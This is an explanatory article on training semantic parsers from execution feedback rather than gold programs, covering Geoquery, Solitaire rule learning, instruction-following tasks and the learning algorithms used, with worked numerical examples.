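# Learning from environment feedback instead of annotated labels: response-driven learning and incidental supervision

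## Learning from a response instead of a label

Response-driven learning trains a model by running its output and checking the result. In most machine learning, a person labels each training input with the correct output, and the model learns to reproduce it. Response-driven learning doesn't need anyone to write the correct output, but the model's output must be something a computer can execute, such as a database query or an instruction to a robot. The training signal is whether the execution did what it should have done. Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010) named the method in *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response*. They were working on systems that turn English questions into database queries, which is still the easiest example for understanding the method.

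### One question about Texas

Their test bed was Geoquery, a small database of US geography. According to UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!*, the project's home page, it holds about 800 facts and comes with 880 English questions, each with a matching query in a formal language. Undergraduates wrote the first 250 of those questions, as *A Database Query Application* records. Clarke and colleagues use this one as their example:

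*What is the largest state that borders Texas?*

The matching query is

`largest(state(next_to(const(texas))))`

and running it on the database returns New Mexico.

The English question is the input. The query is the program, which here means any output a computer can execute (much of the literature uses "logical form" or "meaning representation" instead). New Mexico is the response, which is whatever the environment returns when the program runs. In other settings, the response might be a robot's new position or an error message from faulty code.

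The program runs from the inside out, and UT Austin's *Geoquery*, a reference page for the query language, defines each piece. `const(texas)` picks out Texas, `next_to` collects whatever borders it, and `state` keeps only the states. Going by the borders in The Columbia Encyclopedia's *Texas*, that leaves Oklahoma, Arkansas, Louisiana and New Mexico. (The encyclopedia also lists Mexico, which `state` would remove.) `largest` then keeps the state with the greatest area. The query language has a separate construct for "most populous", which would give a different answer.

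A semantic parser is a model that turns a sentence into a program. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) separates the parser from the executor, which runs the program and computes the result. Because of this separation, the parser doesn't need to store facts about the world. To get the Texas question right, it only has to work out what is being asked, and the database supplies the facts about New Mexico.

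That job is still hard because a program is a structured output, made up of many small decisions that depend on one another. Clarke and colleagues divide these decisions into two kinds. The parser matches words to symbols, such as "borders" to `next_to` and "Texas" to `const(texas)`. It also decides how the symbols nest, for instance whether `state` goes around `next_to` or inside it. One choice can rule out another. The function `length` accepts only rivers, so a parser that has chosen Texas as the argument cannot apply `length` to it.

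The number of possible meanings grows quickly even in this toy domain. After pruning, Clarke and colleagues' parser still had an average of 13 candidate symbols per word. The Texas question has four content words (largest, state, borders, Texas), which at 13 candidates each allow 28,561 combinations, not counting the different ways to nest the symbols.

The standard way to train such a parser is full supervision. The training set pairs each input with a gold program, which is the correct program written by a human annotator, and the learner adjusts itself until it produces the gold programs. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained their system Chill this way on sentences paired with database queries, and it outperformed an existing hand-built interface to the same geography data. A gold program is hard to improve on as a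 training signal because it specifies every one of the small decisions, but getting enough gold programs is difficult.

### What a gold program costs

Someone who knows the formal language has to write each annotation. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, note that the logical languages popular in this research are "understood by few people", since almost nobody outside the field queries a database with them. Dan Roth, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, says in *Incidental Supervision* (2017) that a single annotation commonly takes an expert five minutes. At that rate, annotating the 880 Geoquery questions would take about 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks, for a database of 800 facts. Five minutes is a rule of thumb, and more recent figures for harder databases are higher. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) reports about half an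 hour per question, and *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.5 hours for writing a query for every reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

Expert time does not guarantee a correct program either. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions with gold programs in SQL, the standard database query language. Its annotators worked double-blind, and experts then reviewed the results. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 of its examples and found errors in 52.8% of them. For example, one question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold program uses a column that includes kindergarten. The 52.8% figure includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong programs, so it overstates how often the program was wrong. But Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning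 on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, counted wrong programs separately in a random sample of about 2,500 BIRD training examples and had to correct 52% of the programs. SQL experts checked each example in two to four rounds.

People also phrase the same question in different ways. "What is the capital of Texas?" and "What is Texas' capital?" call for the same program, `capital(const(texas))`. Clarke and colleagues describe how the parsers of the time, which extracted rules from sentence patterns in their training data, could handle the first phrasing and fail on the second because "Texas" was in a different grammatical position. The usual remedy was to annotate more examples to cover the different phrasings. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) counts 877 questions in its version of the Geoquery corpus but only 246 distinct queries once the place names are masked,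 an average of 3.6 phrasings per query, so much of the annotators' work went into repeating the same queries in different words.

The work also does not carry over neatly to a new formal language. Geoquery's original programs are in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Texas group later needed a variable-free language because one of its learning algorithms could not handle variables. Other researchers preferred the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. Here is a simpler question, "What states border Texas?", in all three. The Prolog version comes from a copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and the lambda-calculus version from Kamath and Das (2018), in *A Survey on Semantic Parsing*.

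| Language | Program |
|---|---|
| Prolog | `state(A), next_to(A,B), const(B, stateid(texas))` |
| Functional, without variables | `state(next_to_2(stateid(texas)))` |
| Lambda calculus | `λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)` |

Software can sometimes do the conversion, and UT Austin distributes a script that turns the functional programs back into the original form. But people wrote the SQL queries by hand. One team wrote them for 700 of the questions, and Iyer and colleagues later annotated the rest.

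Some methods reduce the cost of gold programs without eliminating it. Iyer and colleagues used SQL instead of less familiar languages so that they could hire ordinary programmers online. Another method is to generate programs automatically and then find English questions to match. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) uses a language model to suggest the questions, but four experts from Statistics Netherlands still had to check every pair, and many of the Dutch questions needed rewriting. This method also covers only the questions that the generator can produce. Iyer and colleagues cite an experiment with a calendar application in which 48% of the questions users actually asked were outside that set.

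### A verdict in place of a program

Clarke and colleagues proposed to leave the gold program out of training altogether. The parser reads a question and proposes a program. The computer runs it. The learner then receives one piece of information, which is whether the response was the desired one. They call the rule that delivers this verdict the feedback function. For an input x with desired response r, and a proposed program z, it is

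Feedback(x, z) = +1 if execute(z) = r, and −1 otherwise.

The learner never receives the correct program, only a reward based on the database's answer. If the parser proposes `largest(state(next_to(const(texas))))`, the database returns New Mexico and the learner gets +1. If it proposes `largest(state(all))`, the largest of all the states, the database returns Alaska and the learner gets −1.

Learning from responses is attractive because judging an answer takes much less skill than writing a query, though Clarke and colleagues are a little optimistic in saying that any user could do it. People who ask which state bordering Texas is the largest usually don't know the answer. They can look it up more easily than they could learn Prolog, but some questions are harder to check. In an example from Hu and colleagues, "What was the total sales revenue?", the answer depends on how the query treats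 refunds and canceled orders, and a user who sees one plausible number can't tell which choice the program made. However, Iyer and colleagues put a search tool for academic papers online for three days, asked real users to mark results as right or wrong, and found the marks useful for training, although they still paid programmers to write correct queries for the failures.

In the 2010 experiments, Clarke and colleagues ran Geoquery's gold programs to get the correct answers, then used software rather than human judges to check the parser's answers against them. The learner never saw a gold program, yet it came fairly close to a fully supervised version of the same parser. This is good evidence that a verdict on the parser's answer can replace a gold program during learning. The experiments did not measure what it would cost to get those verdicts without gold programs.

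Other researchers were developing similar methods. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge several earlier systems that learned language from the state of an outside world, though the text in those systems referred directly to that world. Liang, Jordan and Klein, in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, trained a parser from questions and their answers, and treated the program linking each question to its answer as a hidden variable. The two lines of work use different names for similar ideas, and Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021), in *Toward Code Generation*, group both under "supervision by denotation", where a denotation is the result of executing a program.

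The proposal requires less annotation, but it also gives the learner less information. The feedback is a single bit, even though the parser made many decisions to produce the program. Suppose the parser proposes `state(next_to(const(texas)))`, which is correct except that `largest` is missing. The database returns four states and the learner gets −1. The Alaska program, which ignores Texas entirely, also gets −1. The signal doesn't show that the first program was nearly right, or which part of it was wrong. Picking one combination out of 28,561 would take about 15 yes-or-no answers even if every answer eliminated half of the remaining options, but a −1 rules out only the proposed program and any others that happen to return the same wrong answer. A learner can make progress only because words recur. For example, "borders" appears in many questions, and evidence about it accumulates across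 them.

Developers now train large language models on checked outcomes at scale, and Zhu and Choi used this kind of training to reach human-level accuracy on database questions.

### The response as an incidental signal

Roth later described the method as one form of incidental supervision, which is learning from weak signals that exist in data or in the environment whether or not anyone annotates for the task. These signals correlate with what the model should learn but don't state it directly, so the learning algorithm has to infer more than it would from labels.

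The response is one kind of incidental signal, alongside others that come from existing text or from combining simpler models. Roth calls it a "simple derivative" of the program, meaning that it follows automatically from the program and is easier to judge than the program itself. He argues that people build models to use them, so a model in use will always produce responses, and the environment will supply feedback on them.

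Some environments can judge a response with less outside help than others. A game can reject an illegal move without human input. But a query that wrongly returns Alaska still runs without an error, so a person or a stored answer is needed to identify the mistake.

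## What is executed and what is compared

The feedback function of Clarke and colleagues returns +1 if execute(z) = r and −1 otherwise. The question x only determines which response r applies, so r has to contain everything the check uses about the question's meaning. Any two programs that return the same response get the same feedback, even if they mean different things, although running them on an altered database can make the check stricter.

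Roth describes the method more generally as supervising the response, which is a simple derivative of the program, and propagating that supervision back to the model that produced the program.

For Geoquery, r is an answer, such as Austin for "What is the capital of Texas?" A person could judge each response instead. Clarke and colleagues report learning curves for up to seven passes over 250 training questions, so that person might have to judge 1,750 responses. The 250 stored answers can be reused in every pass without more human work.

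### A rule checked on ten moves

A rule of a card game has no single answer to store. Goldwasser and Roth, two of the authors of the 2010 paper, ran into this when they tried to teach a computer the rules of Solitaire games by giving it the rules in English. One of their sentences is "You can move any of the top cards to an empty freecell", where a free cell is a spare slot that holds one card. The matching program is a logical formula:

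`move(a1, a2) ← top(a1, x1) ∧ card(a1) ∧ freecell(a2) ∧ empty(a2)`

Under this formula, a player may move a1 to a2 if a1 is the top card of some pile x1 and a2 is an empty free cell. Running the formula on a game position and a proposed move gives "legal" or "illegal".

Goldwasser and Roth tested each formula on ten labeled moves for its rule, five legal and five illegal. A formula earns +1 only if it classifies all ten correctly, so one that calls every move illegal fails. They deliberately kept the set small. The domain has 87 constants (cards, suits and so on) and 14 logical functions, and ten moves are far too few to learn a rule from scratch, so the system has to get the rule from the English sentence and use the moves to reject wrong readings of it.

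The experiment covered ten rules from five games. Goldwasser and Roth took the wording from instructions they found online, split it into single rules, and used ten phrasings of each. They tested the resulting formulas on 900 other moves. Most possible moves in Solitaire are illegal, so they balanced the test set between legal and illegal moves. A formula that classifies every move the same way therefore scores 50%. Each rule's score is the average over its ten phrasings.

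They measured two kinds of generalization. In one experiment, they gave the parser feedback on all ten rules and tested whether its formulas worked on new moves. In the other, they left one rule out of training, then gave the parser the ten phrasings of that rule without feedback, and repeated this for every rule.

| Rule | Before learning | After learning | After learning, rule left out |
|---|---|---|---|
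| Freecell, to a free cell | 76.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Freecell, to a home cell | 53.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| Freecell, to the tableau | 53.6% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Accordion, consecutive left | 64.0% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Accordion, three-card gap | 56.1% | 72.4% | 67.8% |
| Agreement | 74.0% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Alhambra, king | 61.0% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Alhambra, ace | 63.2% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| Aces Up, between | 76.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
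| Aces Up, out | 59.1% | 69.1% | 63.1% |
| Average | 63.6% | 79.3% | 77.6% |

On average, about nine tenths of the improvement remains when the parser has had no feedback on the rule being tested. If the labeled moves had only led the parser to formulas that happened to fit them, most of the improvement should have disappeared, so the parser must have learned something about the language of card games that it could reuse.

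It reused less where a rule had little in common with the others. Goldwasser and Roth single out Accordion's three-card gap rule, which needs a predicate that no other rule uses. But the "out" rule of Aces Up loses more (6 points, against fewer than 5), and they don't explain why.

The absolute scores are less impressive than the transfer. Moving a card to the tableau, the main columns of a Freecell game, requires a different color and the next value in sequence. The formula for this rule has ten conditions, compared with four for the free cell rule, and the learned versions score 64% on a test where always giving the same answer scores 50%. The check may be partly responsible, because a formula that misjudges one move in ten has about a 35% chance of passing on ten random moves. The ten moves stay the same throughout training, so a wrong formula that passes once will keep passing. The parser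 may also have never found a formula that passed for many phrasings, and the averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

An earlier, smaller version of the experiment suggests that more labeled moves wouldn't have helped much. In *Learning from Natural Instructions*, a 2011 conference paper with the same title as the larger study, Goldwasser and Roth taught only the three Freecell rules, with 25 phrasings and 20 labeled moves for each. The formulas scored 95.6%, 67.2% and 62.8% on new moves, within about a point and a half of the later results. This is weak evidence because the learning algorithm changed between the two studies, but the difficulty seems to lie mostly in the sentences.

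### Checking where a sequence of commands leads

When the input is a set of instructions, the program is a series of commands, and the response is the state of the environment after the computer runs them. The natural check is whether the task was completed, which is easier to tell in some environments than in others. *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) found this difference between a puzzle game and Windows help articles.

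In the game Crossblock, the player clears a grid by drawing straight lines, each of which must cross an exact number of squares. Players had written tutorials for 50 of the puzzles, and the system had to turn each tutorial into moves. The result is simple to check because software can detect whether the grid is empty. A sequence of moves that left the puzzle impossible to finish got a reward of −1. A solution got a positive reward, which was larger when the system had linked more of the tutorial's words to moves.

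The Windows articles explained tasks such as deleting a temporary folder, and the system carried them out by clicking and typing in a copy of Windows 2000. An article took about ten actions on average, with about 27 options at each step. Branavan and colleagues wanted to check whether the stated problem was fixed, but they judged this "a challenging system issue in its own right," so they checked whether the instructions could continue. At least one word in the next sentence had to match the name of something on the screen. If the sentence mentions "Run" and the screen shows a Run menu item, the earlier commands were probably right. If nothing matches, one of them was wrong, and the sequence gets a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward rises with the share of words interpreted so far and falls with the number of actions, which discourages aimless clicking.

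This reward is a very indirect test of whether the system understood an article, because an unrelated button with the right name can satisfy it. Training on this reward alone still worked fairly well. The system carried out 37.5% of the test articles entirely correctly, compared with 52.5% under full supervision and 10% for a simple baseline that left-clicked each object named in the text. Annotating 20 of the 70 training articles by hand raised the figure to 47.5%, which closed two thirds of the gap to full supervision.

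The gap was slightly larger in Crossblock, even though the check there tests the actual goal. The system got 45.3% of test puzzles correct, against 63.0% under full supervision. The domains differ in too many ways to blame the check alone, but an obvious weakness of the check is that a system can clear a grid without following the tutorial. When Branavan and colleagues removed all access to the text, their model still solved 34% of the puzzles, so the reward partly encourages playing the game well.

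Navigation instructions call for a different check, because every instruction has its own destination. Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, worked with instructions such as "move forward twice to the chair", which people had already followed through simulated hallways. The recorded routes made it possible to compare a strict check with a loose one on the same data. For a proposed action sequence a,

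V_path(a) = 1 if a is identical to the recorded route, and 0 otherwise;

V_end(a) = 1 if a finishes in the same position and facing the same way, and 0 otherwise.

| Score on held-out instructions | Trained with end-state check | Trained with full-route check |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction carried out correctly | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| Whole sequence carried out correctly | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| Logical form exactly right | 44.0% | 51.1% |

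Knowing the whole route barely helped the system reach the right place. Many of the instructions are as short as "turn left", and for those the end state largely determines the route. The difference in logical forms is bigger, which may be because the looser check accepts more incorrect programs that happen to reach the right place. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because the comparison rests on 105 annotated sentences and the end-state figure had a standard deviation of 6 points between training runs. Even the strict check compares only actions, so neither check can distinguish two logical forms that lead to the same route.

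### A check with another model inside it

In all these designs the executor is ordinary software that does exactly what the program specifies. Riezler, Simianer and Haas (2014), in *Response-based Learning for Grounded Machine Translation*, put a trained model between the output and the response. Their system translated German versions of the Geoquery questions into English. A translation isn't executable, so a semantic parser turned it into a query, which the database ran. The translation passed if the answer matched the one from the gold program for the original English question.

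One original question was "Name prominent elevations in the USA". The German version uses *Erhebungen*, which can mean elevations or surveys. The translation "Give prominent surveys in the US" fails because the parser can't build the right query from it. "Give prominent heights in the US" would pass, although it shares few words with the original. Training on human reference translations would treat "heights" as a departure from the reference, so checking the response allows more varied translations.

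Riezler and colleagues scored each system on how well its translated questions retrieved correct answers, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The untuned translation system scored 60.8. Task feedback alone raised this to 66.8, human reference translations alone to 72.5, and the two together to 78.2. Task feedback therefore added to the gains from references but was much less effective on its own. The check also does not measure style. "How big are the populations of the states which on texas border" passed because the parser could still extract the right query.

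When the check relies on a model, that model's mistakes also affect what the learner learns. The parser in these experiments had been trained on all 880 Geoquery questions with their gold programs, including the 280 test questions, so that a perfect translation would almost always pass. Riezler and colleagues repeated the comparison with a parser trained on only 600 questions, which scored 82.8 even on the original English test questions, so some good translations were bound to fail. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, but the advantage of combining feedback with references over using references alone shrank from almost 6 points to about 3 and was no longer statistically significant. In slides about the work, Riezler and colleagues report similar rankings on a second set of questions and say that extending the parsers to wider coverage is difficult.

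### Who knows the right answer

None of these systems needed a gold program for each input in the learner's own training data, but most still depended on people who knew the right response.

| Task | Response checked against | What people supplied for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Geoquery questions | A stored answer | A gold program for each question, which produced the answer |
| Solitaire rules | Ten labeled moves per rule | 100 labeled moves, sorted by rule |
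| Windows help articles | Names of objects on the screen | One matching procedure for all articles |
| Crossblock puzzles | An empty grid | The rules of the game |
| Navigation | A route or its end state | A recorded route for each instruction |
| Translated questions | The answer to the original question | Gold programs, for both the answers and the parser |

Only the Windows and Crossblock checks work without a label for each question, rule or instruction. Crossblock defines success the same way for every puzzle, so the software can check for it without interpreting the tutorial. The Windows check tests whether the next step is possible, not whether the task succeeded. Neither check depends on a correct interpretation of the particular text, which is why both work without labels and why their results are only loosely connected to the text's meaning.

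Where the right response does depend on the meaning of the input, someone who understood the input has to provide it. Roth writes that the derivative is "bound to be naturally supervised in the environment", and adds "(or teacher)" a few words later. For most of these tasks, much of the supervision comes from a teacher, at least until users start reacting to wrong answers.

The labels are easier to produce than gold programs, but there aren't always fewer of them. All ten phrasings of a Solitaire rule share one formula, so a logician could have covered the whole experiment with ten formulas, while Goldwasser and Roth needed 100 labeled moves. The moves take less expertise to label, since anyone who can play Freecell can do it. Goldwasser and Roth also had to sort the moves by rule, so that each sentence was matched with the right ten. They left the harder case, where all the rules share one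 pool of moves, to future work.

A game program that rejects illegal moves would remove the need for labeled moves, but someone would already have written the rules into that program. Learning the same rules from English would then add little for that game, so the value would have to come from using the parser elsewhere.

Bad references can also lower accuracy. The navigation data that Artzi and Zettlemoyer started from contained nonsensical instructions and wrong routes, so they made a cleaned version with 501 instruction sequences, down from 706. In cross-validation with the end-state check, the system carried out 64% of single instructions correctly on the original data and 82% on the cleaned data. Better training doesn't account for the whole difference, because the two tests divided the data differently and cleaning also removed impossible items from the test. Artzi and Zettlemoyer also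 labeled the words in 12 instruction sequences by hand to give the parser an initial vocabulary, a small amount of conventional annotation in addition to the end-state check.

Sometimes the references already exist because people made them for another reason, which is a large part of the appeal of unit tests and answer keys in training language models. Otherwise, whether they are worth paying for depends on how well the learning generalizes. The Solitaire results are encouraging because a parser trained with feedback on nine rules needed no labeled moves to interpret the tenth, and it usually did almost as well as if it had them.

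## Turning a right-or-wrong signal into a parameter update

A semantic parser's behavior depends on numerical weights, and after each response the learner has to decide which to raise and which to lower. A success is fairly easy to use, because the learner can treat every decision in the program as right. After a failure, it has to work out which decisions caused it. Goldwasser and Roth call this the fault assignment problem. The algorithms researchers tried on it in the early 2010s differ mainly in how they handle failures, and the choice of algorithm changed accuracy on Geoquery by more than 12 percentage points with the same training signal.

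### How the parser scores a program

The parser of Clarke and colleagues picks a program with this rule:

(ŷ, ẑ) = argmax over y and z of w · Φ(x, y, z)

Here x is the question and z is a candidate program. The alignment y records which word goes with which symbol, for instance "borders" with `next_to`. The function Φ turns x, y and z into a list of numbers called features, and w holds one weight for each feature. A candidate's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The argmax picks the candidate with the highest score.

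Some features measure how well a word fits a symbol by comparing it with a short list of words for that symbol, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to recognize synonyms missing from the list. Other features concern how symbols nest. One measures how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical structure, since symbols from grammatically close words are more likely to belong together. Others record which symbols usually combine, regardless of the words.

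The parser can't score every combination one by one, so Clarke and colleagues treat the choice as an integer linear program, an optimization problem in which a solver makes many yes-or-no choices under constraints. Here the constraints are that a word can have only one symbol, a function's argument must have the right type, and the nesting can't be circular.

With a gold program, the blame problem mostly goes away. Suppose the parser answers the Texas question with `state(next_to(const(texas)))` and leaves out `largest`. A standard correction is

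w ← w + Φ(gold program) − Φ(proposed program)

The features that the two programs share cancel out, leaving only those that involve `largest`, so the correction changes only the weights that contributed to the mistake. (Gold programs usually come without alignments, so even a fully supervised learner has to infer them.) Response-driven learning needs a substitute for the gold program in this formula.

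### DIRECT: a classifier for whole programs

Clarke and colleagues proposed two algorithms. DIRECT turns the problem into ordinary yes-or-no classification:

1. For each training question, find the highest-scoring program under the current weights.
2. Run it, and save its features together with the feedback, +1 or −1. Divide the features by the number of words in the question, so that long questions don't count for more than short ones.
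3. Once every question has had its turn, train a classifier on all the examples saved so far, including those from earlier passes.
4. Use the classifier's weights as the parser's weights, and repeat until no new examples appear.

This works because a linear classifier, like the parser, scores a program by computing w · Φ. The classifier accepts a program if its score is high enough, so weights that separate good programs from bad ones should also give good programs high scores in the parser. Clarke and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide gap between the two groups, but other linear classifiers could be used in the same procedure.

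However, the parser has to rank the right program above the other candidates for each question, while the classifier learns to separate good programs from bad ones across all questions. The classifier can do this quite well and still rank two candidates for the same question in the wrong order. It is also trained only on programs that the parser proposed.

Many wrong answers early in training may also reduce accuracy. The starting weights answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly, so the first classifier had about 55 positive examples and 195 negative ones. Accuracy on these questions fell after the first pass and then recovered. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the imbalance caused the drop.

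### AGGRESSIVE: successes as gold programs

AGGRESSIVE throws the failures away and trains on the successes as if an annotator had written them:

1. For each training question, find the highest-scoring program and run it.
2. If the feedback is +1, store the program and its alignment as the training example for that question, replacing any earlier one. If it is −1, leave the stored examples alone.
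3. Train a structured learner on the stored examples, as in full supervision.
4. Repeat with the new weights until the stored examples stop changing.

After a success, DIRECT records only that the program is good, while AGGRESSIVE, the structured learner, also assumes that the program is better than every alternative for the same question. In the Texas example, the alternatives are every other way of choosing and nesting the symbols, so a single +1 lowers the scores of thousands of programs that nobody has run. This is a strong assumption, because the stored program might have reached the right answer by accident, in which case the learner also lowers the score of the correct program.

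The choice of structured learner matters because many learning algorithms change their weights only after a mistake. Such an algorithm would often learn nothing from the programs stored in AGGRESSIVE, since each was the parser's top choice when it received its +1. Clarke and colleagues avoid this by using a structural support vector machine, which requires the stored program to outscore each alternative by a margin that is larger when the two differ in more decisions. A stored program that is only narrowly ahead therefore still leads to an update.

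At the start there are only about 55 successes to train on. The new weights then solve some further questions, those successes join the stored set, and the process continues. The two algorithms and the fully supervised version of the parser scored as follows:

| Training method | Accuracy on 250 training questions | Accuracy on 250 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| AGGRESSIVE | 82.4% | 73.2% |
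| Gold programs | 87.6% | 80.4% |

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the program returned the right answer. On the test set, AGGRESSIVE answered 10 more questions correctly than DIRECT and 18 fewer than the version trained on gold programs. Some of the errors come from the parser itself, because even when trained on gold programs it got one in eight of its training questions wrong.

DIRECT is weaker overall, but it solves some questions that AGGRESSIVE misses. On the training data, both algorithms were right on 66.8% of questions, AGGRESSIVE alone on 16% and DIRECT alone on 8.8%. At least one of them was right on more than 91% of the questions, above the 87.6% for gold programs. Running both would not be enough to reach that figure, because a system would also have to know which one to trust when they disagree. But because the two only partly overlap, Clarke and colleagues thought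 a method combining them might do better than either.

### The combined perceptron

Goldwasser and Roth built such a method from the perceptron, a simple algorithm that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. For each question:

1. Find the highest-scoring program and run it.
2. If the feedback is +1, store the program as the latest success for this question and leave the weights as they are.
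3. If the feedback is −1 and there is a stored success from an earlier pass, move toward the success and away from the failure: w ← w + Φ(success) − Φ(failure).
4. If the feedback is −1 and there is no stored success, move away from the failure: w ← w − Φ(failure).

The update in step 3 is the supervised correction, with a past success in place of the gold program. Parts that appear in both the stored program and the predicted one cancel out, so the learner changes only the weights for the parts that differ. The parser can succeed on a question in one pass and fail on it in the next, because updates for other questions change weights that the questions share. The learner can then use the stored success to correct the failure. As more questions acquire a stored success, step 3 replaces step 4 and training becomes more like full supervision. A perceptron learns from mistakes, so it would have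 been a poor choice for AGGRESSIVE, which has none to learn from, but here it can learn from the parser's failures.

Step 4 is much cruder because it lowers the weight of everything in the failed program, including the parts that were right. Failures are also very common early in training, so Goldwasser and Roth cap the number of these updates at the number of successes so far.

### Dividing the blame

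They then refined step 4 so that it would put most of the blame on the doubtful parts of a program. Their example is the question "What is the population of the largest city in New York?", for which the parser proposes

`population(largest(city(new_york_city)))`

The mistake is that "New York" should refer to the state. Goldwasser and Roth assume that the feedback is −1, although a real database might well return the right number anyway, because New York City is also the largest city in the state. The crude update would penalize `largest` as heavily as `new_york_city`, even though `largest` is correct.

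The refined version keeps a count of how each word was interpreted in the successful programs. From the counts it estimates p(part | words), the probability of a given interpretation for those words. When a program fails and there is no stored success, each part of it receives its own update:

w ← w − φ(part) · (1 − p(part | words))

Here φ(part) denotes that part's features. A part loses almost nothing if successful programs have nearly always used it for the same words, and almost the full amount if they have rarely used it.

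The following example uses invented numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves out the nesting decisions and uses a single feature, with a value of 1, for each pairing of a word with a symbol.

| Part of the failed program | Uses in successful programs | p | Crude penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "population" as `population` | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "largest" as `largest` | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
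| "city" as `city` | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| "New York" as `new_york_city` | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

The crude update spreads a total penalty of 4 evenly, while the weighted update puts 80% of its total penalty of 0.75 on "New York".

Whether this helps depends on the competing interpretations. Say that "New York" has a weight of 2.0 as the city and 1.8 as the state, while "largest" has a weight of 1.5 as `largest` and 0.9 as `major`, a symbol for major cities and rivers. After the crude update, the city reading falls to 1.0 and `largest` to 0.5, so the parser correctly chooses the state but wrongly switches to `major`. After the weighted update, the city reading falls to 1.4 and `largest` only to 1.45, so the parser switches to the state and keeps `largest`.

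This weighting is a guess based on past successes, and it can be wrong. If "population" had never appeared in a successful program, its estimated probability would be zero and it would receive the full penalty of 1, more than the part that was actually at fault. Early in training, most parts have not yet appeared in a successful program, so the weighted update is nearly the same as the crude one. Goldwasser and Roth acknowledge both problems. They also point out that the method needs parts that recur. A decision that depended on the entire sentence would hardly ever appear twice, so there would be nothing to count. Language meets this requirement well because a phrase like "New York" appears in many questions.

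With the crude update, the combined perceptron answered 79.6% of the 250 test questions correctly. Weighted blame raised this to 81.6%, a difference of five questions. That difference alone is weak evidence, but the weighted version also did better when Goldwasser and Roth trained on 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions, so the improvement is probably real.

### Maximizing the chance of the right answer

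DIRECT, AGGRESSIVE and the combined perceptron all run one program per question in each pass. Liang and colleagues instead look at many candidates at once and ask how likely the parser is to get the answer right by any of them. Their parser gives every candidate program a probability that depends on its score:

p(z | x) = exp(w · φ(x, z)) / Σ exp(w · φ(x, z′))

The sum runs over all candidates z′ for the question x, so the probabilities add up to 1. The program is a hidden variable, which means that the learner never observes it and has to consider the possibilities. The probability of the right answer r is the total probability of the programs that return it:

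p(r | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with execute(z) = r

This total is the marginal likelihood. Training looks for the weights that maximize its logarithm, summed over the training questions, minus a small penalty on large weights:

O(w) = Σ log p(r | x) − (λ/2)‖w‖²

To climb toward a maximum, the learner needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which O increases fastest. Leaving out the penalty term, the gradient for one question is

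E[φ(x, z) | execute(z) = r] − E[φ(x, z)]

The left-hand term is the probability-weighted average of the features over the programs that return the right answer. The right-hand term is the same average over all candidates. A feature gains weight if it is more common among the programs that return the right answer than among all candidates.

The formula resembles the supervised correction, with an average over working programs where the gold program used to be. Here is how it assigns blame in the Texas question, again with invented probabilities and only four candidates:

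| Candidate program | Response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The largest state that borders Texas | New Mexico | 0.20 |
| The state bordering Texas that has the highest point | New Mexico | 0.05 |
| All states that border Texas | Four states | 0.30 |
| The largest of all states | Alaska | 0.45 |

Two of the programs return New Mexico, so the marginal likelihood is 0.25. Among those two, the intended program has a share of 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. Counting how often each symbol appears gives the gradient:

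| Symbol | Average among working programs | Average among all candidates | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| `next_to` | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| `const(texas)` | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| `largest` | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| `highest` | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| `all` | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The feedback function gives both failed programs −1, but the gradient changes their probabilities very differently because `next_to` and `const(texas)` also appear in the programs that work. After one step of size 1 along the gradient, the probability of the Alaska program drops from 0.45 to 0.19. The program that lists the bordering states is also wrong, but it lacks only `largest`, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.41. In the next step, `largest` has a bigger gradient, so that program falls back to 0.38 while the chance of a right answer rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Comparing candidates this way recovers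 much of the information about near misses that a single −1 leaves out.

The weight for `highest` also increases, since the objective counts every program that returns the right answer, regardless of the program's meaning. Training on other questions has to correct this, and sometimes it doesn't. After training on Geoquery, Liang and colleagues' parser linked the word "sparse" to elevation with a probability of 1.00 and to population density with 0.00. Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest elevation, so both readings gave the same answer.

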